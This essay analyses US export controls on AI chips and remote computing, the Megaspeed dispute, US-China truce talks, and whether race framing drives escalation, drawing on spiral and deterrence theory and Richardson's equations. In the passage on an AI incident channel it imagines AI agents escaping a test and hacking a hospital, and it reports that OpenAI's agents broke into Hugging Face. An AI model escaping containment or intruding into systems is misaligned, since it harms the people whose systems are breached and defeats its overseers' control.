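BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Law firms' summaries of the rule, such as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), refer to "super intelligence chips", which are ordinary AI chips. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not the superintelligence of the race debate, which nobody has built. An official who promises American leadership in "super intelligence" may therefore mean only data centres and chatbots.

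The rule has three main parts.

| What BIS controls | When a supplier needs a licence | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres outside the United States | The centre will provide more than 12 million points of computing power to companies from China or another listed country | Systems used only to recommend products, services or content |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | The supplier is sending advanced AI chips or servers there | Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier reports each month |
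| Chip factories outside China | The factory is making advanced AI chips for a designer that BIS has not approved | Approved or authorised designers |

The points are the same as in the earlier rules, so 12 million points equals about 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of the newer B200s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The 10,000 H100s in the imaginary order would be about 13 times the limit. Suppliers must combine the totals for centres that share work, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a large job among several small sites.

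BIS has set the limit low enough to keep Chinese companies from renting the huge clusters used to train today's leading models, but an efficient developer could still do serious work below it. With 758 H100s, Meta would have needed about four years to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. But DeepSeek's V3 took only 2.79 million chip-hours, so a company renting just under the limit could finish a similar run in about five months.

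The exemption for American cloud companies covers the new country licence but not the data-centre control, so it is narrower than early descriptions might suggest. A company like Microsoft can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without the country licence, but it needs a licence to rent more than the permitted amount to a Chinese customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) makes the same distinction. The rule's text also leaves out data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Malaysia.

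Enforcement depends on suppliers, who must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, the supplier must presume that the sale needs a licence. Centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says a licence is also needed when someone else uses the rented chips to train models for a Chinese company.

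WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had asked Congress for a law to control remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed one. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already banned supplying chips to a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. Companies that relied on its earlier advice may therefore have been unknowingly breaking the rules for three years. A court could reject BIS's claim to legal authority or its reading of the 2023 rule.

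The first effects support the view that computing power matters. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba warned that it might scale back its data-centre plans. The Straits Times reported that banks had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia that ByteDance was going to use. The Chinese companies have some reason to exaggerate, because Beijing may give them more help if they seem badly hurt. But they also need to reassure shareholders, so they would be unlikely to tell investors that their next models may be late if they could easily replace the chips.

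### Megaspeed, and who holds the pen

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia. Since 2024, American authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed also diverted Nvidia chips to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, and Singapore's police are also investigating.

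Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that inspections involving BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer* noted that none of the three has publicly confirmed this.

Officials argued for months about whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. On 13 November 2026, Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the U.S. Trade Representative had all wanted to list it, but that Commerce "has the pen" (The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). Unnamed people told reporters that Lutnick had resisted because a listing could inflame trade tensions with China. The Commerce Department denied reports of a confrontation between Bessent and Lutnick. Voice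 of America reported that when journalists asked Trump about the dispute, he said there were "two different views", one friendlier and one more likely to lead to confrontation, and that he understood both.

The limit on sales seemed unclear. The Korea Times quoted Bessent as saying that Trump wanted China to get no Nvidia chip above the H100, although the U.S. government had been licensing the H200 since January. A week later he said the limit was the H200.

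In its announcement, BIS described the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual way for an agency to describe its own rule. Rush Doshi attributed the rule to the Nvidia scandal. Huang had resigned on 12 November during scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and BIS released the rule four days later. The scandal may well have determined when the rule came out and which department won the argument, but it is unlikely to explain the contents, because the document is 132 pages long and BIS had wanted powers over remote access for some time.

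On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, the same day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. One of the six is Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. In *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Alibaba calls the decision "erroneous" and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. These were the department's first additions to the list since October 2025, the month of the truce with China.

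### Congress after the midterms

Congress has mostly pushed for stricter controls, with support from both parties, but it has passed few of its own proposals. The annual defence act of December 2025 left out a plan to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, though the January 2026 rule on the H200 included a weaker version.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act that same month. The bill, which has not become law, would give BIS clear authority over computing power that foreign rivals rent through the cloud. The AI Overwatch Act, which Senator Jim Banks is promoting, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. Senator Pete Ricketts's MEGA Act would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026). The Commerce Department listed the company before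 Congress could vote on the bill.

The Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026. Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Passing them will not necessarily be harder, because Democrats such as Maria Cantwell and Elizabeth Warren have attacked the Commerce Department on the same grounds as the Republicans Banks and Ricketts. House Democrats have also opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of Megaspeed, and a Democratic majority can issue subpoenas. The main uncertainty is whether Trump would veto a bill that limits his freedom to bargain with Xi.

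Huang made his case to Congress again on 1 December, writing that a total ban would speed up China's own industry and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". He accepted that sales needed national security limits. His critics later used almost the same words about leadership to argue for the ban.

### A truce in two-month pieces

When Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Washington cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspended for a year its new rule on subsidiaries of listed companies. China suspended the mineral rules it had issued that month and its December 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

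Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists four results of the first two meetings: new bodies for trade and investment, a plan to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. The goods are mostly farm products and consumer items, which are much easier to bargain over than chips.

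The remote-access rule came three days before the Shenzhen summit. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated understandings between the leaders. Xi and Trump were nonetheless warm in public. Xi spoke of "strategic stability" and managing differences. Trump talked about farmers, Iran and their personal friendship, and told Xi "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge.

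On 24 November, the day after Washington listed the Alibaba subsidiary, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban until 27 January 2027. Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension end on 27 November, as scheduled. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension "continued goodwill". Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund was less positive in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noting that exporters still need ordinary licences, that China still forbids sales to American military users, and that the extension lasts only two months.

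A short extension both keeps the minerals flowing and gives China something to withdraw soon after the tariff truce ends on 10 January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over China's excess factory capacity, so the truce may not last until then. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What the leaders agreed about AI

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI had recommended seeking this promise. Neither government can verify that the other is keeping it, but the promise is clear, and both included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

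The agreements of 2026 are broader and less clear. After the Washington summit in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing evidently did not want to adopt an American term that suggests the talks cover a far more powerful technology than they do.

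An incident channel could help even governments that distrust each other. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Chinese officials would have no quick way to tell whether it was an accident or an attack. A call from Washington would give them a reason to check before responding, though it would not prove that the break-in was an accident. The channel would help much less with a deliberate attack, because the attacker could also call and claim it was an accident.

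After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described a larger agreement, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He called it one of the trip's main achievements.

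Taken literally, this would go well beyond the 2024 statement, because it would cover conventional weapons. But Bessent did not define a "major" action, and a commander who spends ten seconds approving a list of a thousand targets is still "involved" in the decision. He was also describing the agreement in a television interview, and the report quotes no Chinese official confirming it. Until the two governments publish the same text, the agreement is better evidence of what Washington wanted to announce than of what either military will do.

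Bessent saw no conflict between this agreement and the contest over chips. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also said the United States did not want to separate its economy from China's and needed only to "de-risk."

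## Does the framing cause escalation?

Bessent's hope of keeping the American lead without separating the two economies assumes that Beijing will tolerate being kept behind as long as trade continues. Many critics of American policy doubt this. They argue that treating China as a military peer in a technology race makes China behave more like one, roughly as follows:

1. American officials come to see AI and chips as a military race with China.
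2. They adopt policies that China's conduct alone would not have led them to adopt.
3. Beijing reads those policies as hostile.
4. Beijing responds with measures of its own.
5. American officials take the response as proof that they were right about China.

Any step in this sequence may fail to happen. If officials would have chosen the same policies anyway, the framing describes those policies but doesn't cause them. If Beijing resents the policies but does little in response, they don't lead to escalation.

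### How race talk could feed itself

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the hazard of talking about an AI race from that of an actual race. The dangers they considered were that developers would neglect safety and that conflict would become more likely. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise argued that describing AI development as an arms race misrepresents the technology's risks and adds new ones.

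Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who had just spent a year on the State Department's policy planning staff, applied similar reasoning to the whole relationship in *The China Trap* (2022). She accepted that China had become more coercive, but argued that American tariffs, sanctions and export controls reinforced Beijing's belief that the United States would never tolerate a more powerful China. In her view, American officials habitually countered every Chinese initiative without deciding what they wanted to achieve, and each side's efforts to protect itself prompted the other to do more.

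Arbel and Tokson use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. They think talk of an AI race may be one, because each country's investment in AI looks to the other like a sign of aggressive intent. They say the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma as well as describing one.

A frame can cause escalation without anyone saying anything false. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He conceded that if both countries built, Britain would have spent a lot of money and be no better off. Jervis pointed out that the author never mentioned that neither country might build. An official who compares an American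 lead in AI only with a Chinese lead may also be leaving out options.

### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis did not think restraint was always wise. His 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, sets out two opposite ways for governments to stumble into war. The MIT OpenCourseWare teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises them.

In the spiral model, a government punishes a rival, hoping it will behave better, but the punishment frightens or angers the rival into behaving worse. The government decides it was too lenient and punishes harder. Two countries with only minor differences can end up at war this way. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession, hoping for goodwill, and the rival concludes that threats work. The rival demands more, and when the government finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it and goes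 too far. MIT Seminar XXI's *Realism, Liberalism, and the Rise of China* (2025) gives the First World War as the usual example of a spiral and the Second as that of failed deterrence.

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican who had chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, hold the deterrence view of China. In *No Substitute for Victory* (2024), they urged the United States to win its competition with China instead of managing it. In *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply*, they answered their critics by arguing that Communist dictatorships become more aggressive as they grow more comfortable. They took this idea from Richard Pipes, a historian who worked in Reagan's White House, and cited the 1970s, when in their view American conciliation invited Soviet aggression. Their more recent example is Biden's warning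 to Xi in March 2022 not to give Russia material support for its war in Ukraine. They wrote that Xi gave that support anyway and Washington barely reacted, and they feared this would embolden him over Taiwan.

Rush Doshi shares much of their view of China's ambitions but disagreed about the remedy. He thought a more aggressive American policy would make conflict much more likely, according to ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?*. So people can agree that China's aims are dangerous and still disagree about how Beijing responds to pressure.

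The MIT handout suggests some ways to tell which model fits. Concessions are risky if the rival has wider aims than it admits, if it is strong, or if it gains something that helps it take more later. Firmness is risky if the rival sincerely believes its claim is legitimate, whether or not others agree. These tests lead to different results for chips and Taiwan. Computing power accumulates, so selling it in bulk to a strong rival could help that rival take more later. Beijing sincerely regards Taiwan as its own, so American firmness there can look like aggression. But Taiwan would also be a gain that China could build on, as Colby argues, so concessions there would be risky too.

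Punishment can also fail because the target wants it. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis compared this to the folk tale of Br'er Rabbit, who begs not to be thrown into the brier patch, where he is at home. He thought such cases were rare among states, but American chip bans may be a partial one. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to stop relying on Nvidia, and in 2026 it kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington had licensed.

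### Richardson's arms race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist and Quaker who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, devised a simple mathematical model of arms races in the 1930s. If x is the level of American arms and y the level of Chinese arms, they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

Here a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and m and n measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The last terms, g and h, are each side's hostility whatever the other does. Arms stop changing when both equations equal zero, which happens at

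x = (ng + ah) / (mn − ab) and y = (mh + bg) / (mn − ab).

The table keeps m and n at 1. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of either country.

| Case | Values | American arms | Chinese arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | a = b = 0.5, g = h = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The United States is more hostile | g = 2 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| China is more hostile | h = 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| The United States reacts more strongly | a = 0.9 | 3.45 | 2.73 |
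| Both react more strongly | a = b = 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| China gives way under pressure | b = −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| China gives way, and the United States is more hostile | b = −0.5, g = 2 | 2 | 0 |

If either country becomes more hostile, both end up with more arms, so a joint rise does not show which country started it. The country that changed ends up with somewhat more arms than the other, but this is hard to use in practice because real arsenals start at different sizes and contain different weapons. The timing of each buildup is more useful. If American hostility jumps from 1 to 2 in the starting case, American arms begin to grow at once, while Chinese arms stay at 2 until American arms have grown. Timing can also mislead, because governments react to plans as well as arms, as both did in 2017 and 2018.

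Framing could enter the model as hostility (g) or as a stronger reaction (a). Weiss describes a habit of countering every Chinese initiative, which is a stronger reaction. If both countries adopt it, it is more dangerous than hostility. When the two countries' reactions (a and b) are both 0.5, mutual hostility of 1 produces arms of 2 on each side. At 0.9 the same hostility produces arms of 10, and at 1 arms grow without limit.

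The last two rows show the deterrence view. If b is negative, China arms less when the United States arms more, and extra American hostility reduces Chinese arms to zero. Much of Weiss's disagreement with Pottinger and Gallagher is therefore about whether b is positive or negative.

Richardson said that his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. The equations leave out bargaining, allies, geography, the quality of weapons and the decision to go to war. They also treat hostility as fixed, although governments can change their minds about each other. And they measure "arms" as a single number, which hides the difference between a warship and an export rule.

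### Do race messages change minds?

American officials had adopted the language of rivalry by 2018. Shifrinson (2020), in *Neo-Primacy and the Pitfalls of US Strategy toward China*, observed that both parties had come to support sustained competition with China within about five years. It is harder to show that the language of rivalry changed anyone's preferences.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several messages on American adults in June 2018 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They told all participants that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article in which a security official urged the United States to stay ahead. Others read a warning about catastrophic war or an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read no article.

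On average, people weakly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Answers to the two questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Those who had read the warning about war favoured cooperation over military investment. These results suggest that the public does not see racing and cooperating as opposites, and that a message about the dangers of a race can make cooperation more attractive. But because even the control group had read that an arms race was beginning, the experiment cannot show the effect of that claim.

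Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested the security dilemma more directly in 2024, with parallel experiments in China and the United States. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking among the public in both countries, and that asking people to consider the other side's point of view could backfire when they felt their own country's identity or goals were under threat. Better explanations may therefore not be enough to stop a spiral of escalation.

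Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Hawkish people were more supportive. Surprisingly, so were people who saw AI as risky, perhaps because they thought their country needed dangerous technology to protect itself. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for military AI. The researchers did not vary what people read, so the survey cannot show whether describing AI as a race makes people hawkish or appeals to people who already are.

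The participants in these experiments and surveys were ordinary citizens. Officials know more about China, have careers at stake and read classified intelligence, so they may react differently.

### What Washington might have done otherwise

The clearest sign that framing shaped policy is Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, which left the October 2022 chip rule without an end point. A policy made only in response to Chinese conduct would normally include conditions Beijing could meet to have the restrictions lifted. Defenders would say the rule responded to what China *could* do with the chips. That may be a good reason, but it depends on having already decided that China is a military threat.

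The allied governments of the Netherlands and Japan saw the same Chinese conduct as the United States did, but they acted later, under American pressure and with narrower aims. The comparison is rough because their companies depended heavily on Chinese customers, and because the United States would probably do most of the fighting in a war over Taiwan.

The framing did not determine policy in detail, since officials both loosened and tightened the chip controls in 2025 and 2026 in the name of staying ahead. Rivalry also explains little about how governments regulate AI at home. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms appear together in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The best-connected terms included "risk", "right" and "privacy" in the American texts, and a word that means both safety and security in the Chinese ones. Documents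 about governing AI would be expected to contain few military terms, but the findings do show that military rivalry has not taken over all official writing on AI.

### The missile gap

The best example of a mistaken frame leading a country to build weapons is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, using a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The next year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

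Satellite photographs soon showed otherwise, and by September 1961 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The true number was even smaller. The United States was well ahead, but Kennedy's administration continued a large build-up, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He also thought the American build-up had probably encouraged the Soviet one. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

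This closely matches what critics of the China framing fear, including the policy continuing after the error behind it was corrected. But Soviet conduct also mattered. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, so Americans were partly believing what he wanted them to believe. His retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave Moscow another strong reason to build more.

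The comparison with China is weaker because the dispute over Soviet missiles was about how many there were, which satellites could settle. Washington has a fairly good idea of how many ships, missiles and chip factories China has, and the disagreement is mostly about what Beijing intends to do with them.

### What Beijing believed, and what it spent

Beijing saw the controls as hostile, as Xi's 2023 speech about containment shows. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, a Chinese scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that this happens because people who believe one side's gain is the other's loss interpret even precautions as offensive moves.

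However, Chinese suspicion of the United States is much older than the framing. Pottinger and Gallagher point out that Chinese leaders felt threatened throughout the decades of engagement, when American trade and investment were helping China grow. Weiss herself dates the turn in Chinese policy to 2008, a decade before Washington made strategic competition its official policy. The financial crisis that year convinced Beijing that it had little to learn from American economic management, and riots in Tibet, which officials blamed on outsiders, fed its fear of foreign plots. Beijing therefore became more confident, which fits Pipes's theory, and more afraid, which fits the spiral model, at about the same time.

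Spending on chips is a better test because it shows what China did as well as what it said. The trade association SEMI publishes annual figures for sales of chipmaking equipment in China, including sales to foreign companies' factories there.

| Year | Equipment sales in China | Share of world sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.4 billion | 12% |
| 2017 | $8.2 billion | 15% |
| 2019 | $13.5 billion | 23% |
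| 2021 | $29.6 billion | 29% |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | 42% |

China's share rose by about one percentage point a year from 2014 to 2017. It rose by three to four points a year from 2017 to 2021, after the ban on ZTE and the measures against Huawei, and by eight points a year from 2022 to 2024. This is roughly what one would expect if American restrictions made China buy faster. But some of the acceleration after 2017 would have happened anyway, because factories planned in 2014 take years to build and equip. Some of the purchases after 2022 were also stockpiling, which shifts spending earlier without necessarily adding to it.

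China's national chip funds are weaker evidence of a response to American pressure than their sizes suggest. The third fund, set up in 2024, is about 69 percent larger than the second, but it runs for 15 years and the other two run for ten each. That works out to about 14, 20 and 23 billion yuan a year for the three funds, so the larger annual increase came between the first and the second. In 2015, advisers had already recommended both later funds. American pressure probably made China's effort larger and faster, but did not start it.

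Superintelligence is a contrasting case. Werner (2024) warned in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that Chinese leaders also hear American companies' claims that the winner of the race will dominate permanently. If they believed those claims, it would make sense for them to do whatever it took to catch up, or to stop everyone's progress. They have now heard such claims for years, and there is still little public evidence that they are racing to superintelligence. Talk of a race evidently does not always cause one. China has responded much more strongly to restrictions that hurt its companies than to predictions about the future of AI.

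The dispute over rare earths clearly shows the last step, in which a Chinese response confirms American suspicions. American officials saw China's October 2025 rules as an attempt to control the world's supply chains. But pressure from China's control over magnets also made Washington more willing to bargain and led both governments to suspend some of their restrictions, at least for a time. This may also have taught Beijing that pressure works on the United States. Weiss observed in 2022 that officials on both sides believed the other respected only strength, and the truce gave both some reason to keep believing it.

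### Warmer words, tighter rules

Hostile language does not seem to drive American technology controls directly. In 2026, the Pentagon stopped calling China a strategic competitor, and Trump and Xi met three times and praised each other. Yet in November, days before the third meeting, Washington restricted the chips that Chinese companies could rent abroad.

One explanation is that Trump had softened his description of China as an enemy without giving up the idea of a race. In September he was still writing that whoever wins AI wins. A government can be friendly to a competitor and still want to hold it back. Officials and members of Congress also kept using the ideas of earlier years, and a scandal over Nvidia's customers gave them a chance to act on them. The president's tone is therefore a poor measure of the framing behind export rules.

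Beijing's response was also milder than we would expect in a spiral. It threatened countermeasures, but eight days after the rule came out it extended its suspension of the mineral ban. A few weeks are too short to show that it has decided not to retaliate, but they do show that leaders can choose not to answer a hostile step at once, which Richardson's equations don't allow for.

### Conduct, companies and politics

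Other causes could have produced much of the same escalation. Weiss lists Chinese actions that would have alarmed any American government, including the repression of Uyghurs, the end of democratic freedoms in Hong Kong, dangerous interceptions of foreign aircraft and a rapid expansion of nuclear and conventional forces.

In early 2018, the Carnegie Endowment's *Creating an Unstable Asia* predicted that Trump's new strategy for the region would provoke China, alarm other Asian countries and lead to a tense, zero-sum competition. Relations with China did become much tenser, but Beijing alarmed some of China's neighbours more than Washington did. In 2023 the Philippines, which disputes parts of the South China Sea with China, gave American forces access to four more bases. Filipino leaders had reason to worry about China regardless of American framing, because they had their own experience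 of Chinese coastguard ships.

Company interests matter too, but they do not all favour escalation. Some AI and defence firms gained from talk of a race, while Nvidia spent years lobbying to sell to China. The dispute with Japan also showed that an industry can present its losses as a security problem even when its rival is not a military enemy.

Domestic politics may be the hardest cause of escalation to separate from framing. *The U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Allison, 2020) describes a basic rule of politics: never let a serious political rival look tougher than you on national security. This gives politicians a reason to support harsh policies whether or not they work. But the rule applies to China only once voters and politicians see China as a security problem, so the framing helps create the political pressure.

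China faces similar pressure. Duck of Minerva's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington* blames nationalism in both countries and doubts that either government's intentions are purely defensive. Beijing also has an interest in blaming American fear. Heritage Foundation's *Why China Weaponized the Thucydides Trap* argues that the Communist Party has used Allison's "Thucydides trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend towards war, to present the United States as the source of the trouble. This interest is a reason to be wary when Chinese officials blame American fear, but they could still be right.

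If the two countries' aims really conflict, changing the framing will not end the competition. Another MIT OpenCourseWare handout reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception worsens, and distinguishes them from "tragic" spirals, which arise from real competition for security. Better information could slow a spiral of misperception, but a tragic spiral would continue even if each side understood the other perfectly.

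### Trade retaliation and war

The evidence that framing contributed to escalation is much stronger for trade and technology than for war. Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* describes "an escalatory cycle of exclusion and retaliation", and the record of chip rules and mineral licences broadly fits that description. But China mostly responded to economic measures in kind, and the dispute stayed commercial even when both countries' tariffs passed 100 percent in April 2025.

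Economic pressure can lead to war. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina. American officials hoped to restrain Japan, but Japanese leaders decided to seize oil in South-East Asia before their reserves ran out, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Chips are less urgent than oil, because an army can keep fighting for a long time without new AI processors. They would become more urgent if Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close and that they could not catch up. Werner thinks China might then try to stop Taiwan's chip production or even take the island. This is probably the most dangerous effect that talk of a race could have, but Chinese leaders do not seem to hold those beliefs now.

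A separate cycle of action and reaction over Taiwan began long before the competition over AI. Weiss traces several recent steps. In August 2020 Alex Azar, the American health secretary, became the most senior cabinet member to visit Taiwan since 1979, and China sent combat aircraft across the centre line of the Taiwan Strait. In October 2021 China sent 93 aircraft into Taiwan's air defence zone in three days, which she says was a response to American-led exercises nearby. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited in August 2022, and China held threatening exercises and missile tests around the island.

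Chip policy explains little of this sequence. The broader framing of China as a rival may explain more, since it gives American politicians a reason to show support for Taiwan. Weiss objects mainly to support that is more symbolic than useful. A cabinet secretary's visit does not help Taiwan resist an invasion, but Beijing may feel obliged to respond to it. Anti-ship missiles would help, although Beijing objects to those too. Someone who fears a spiral and someone who fears weak deterrence could both prefer the missiles to the visit.
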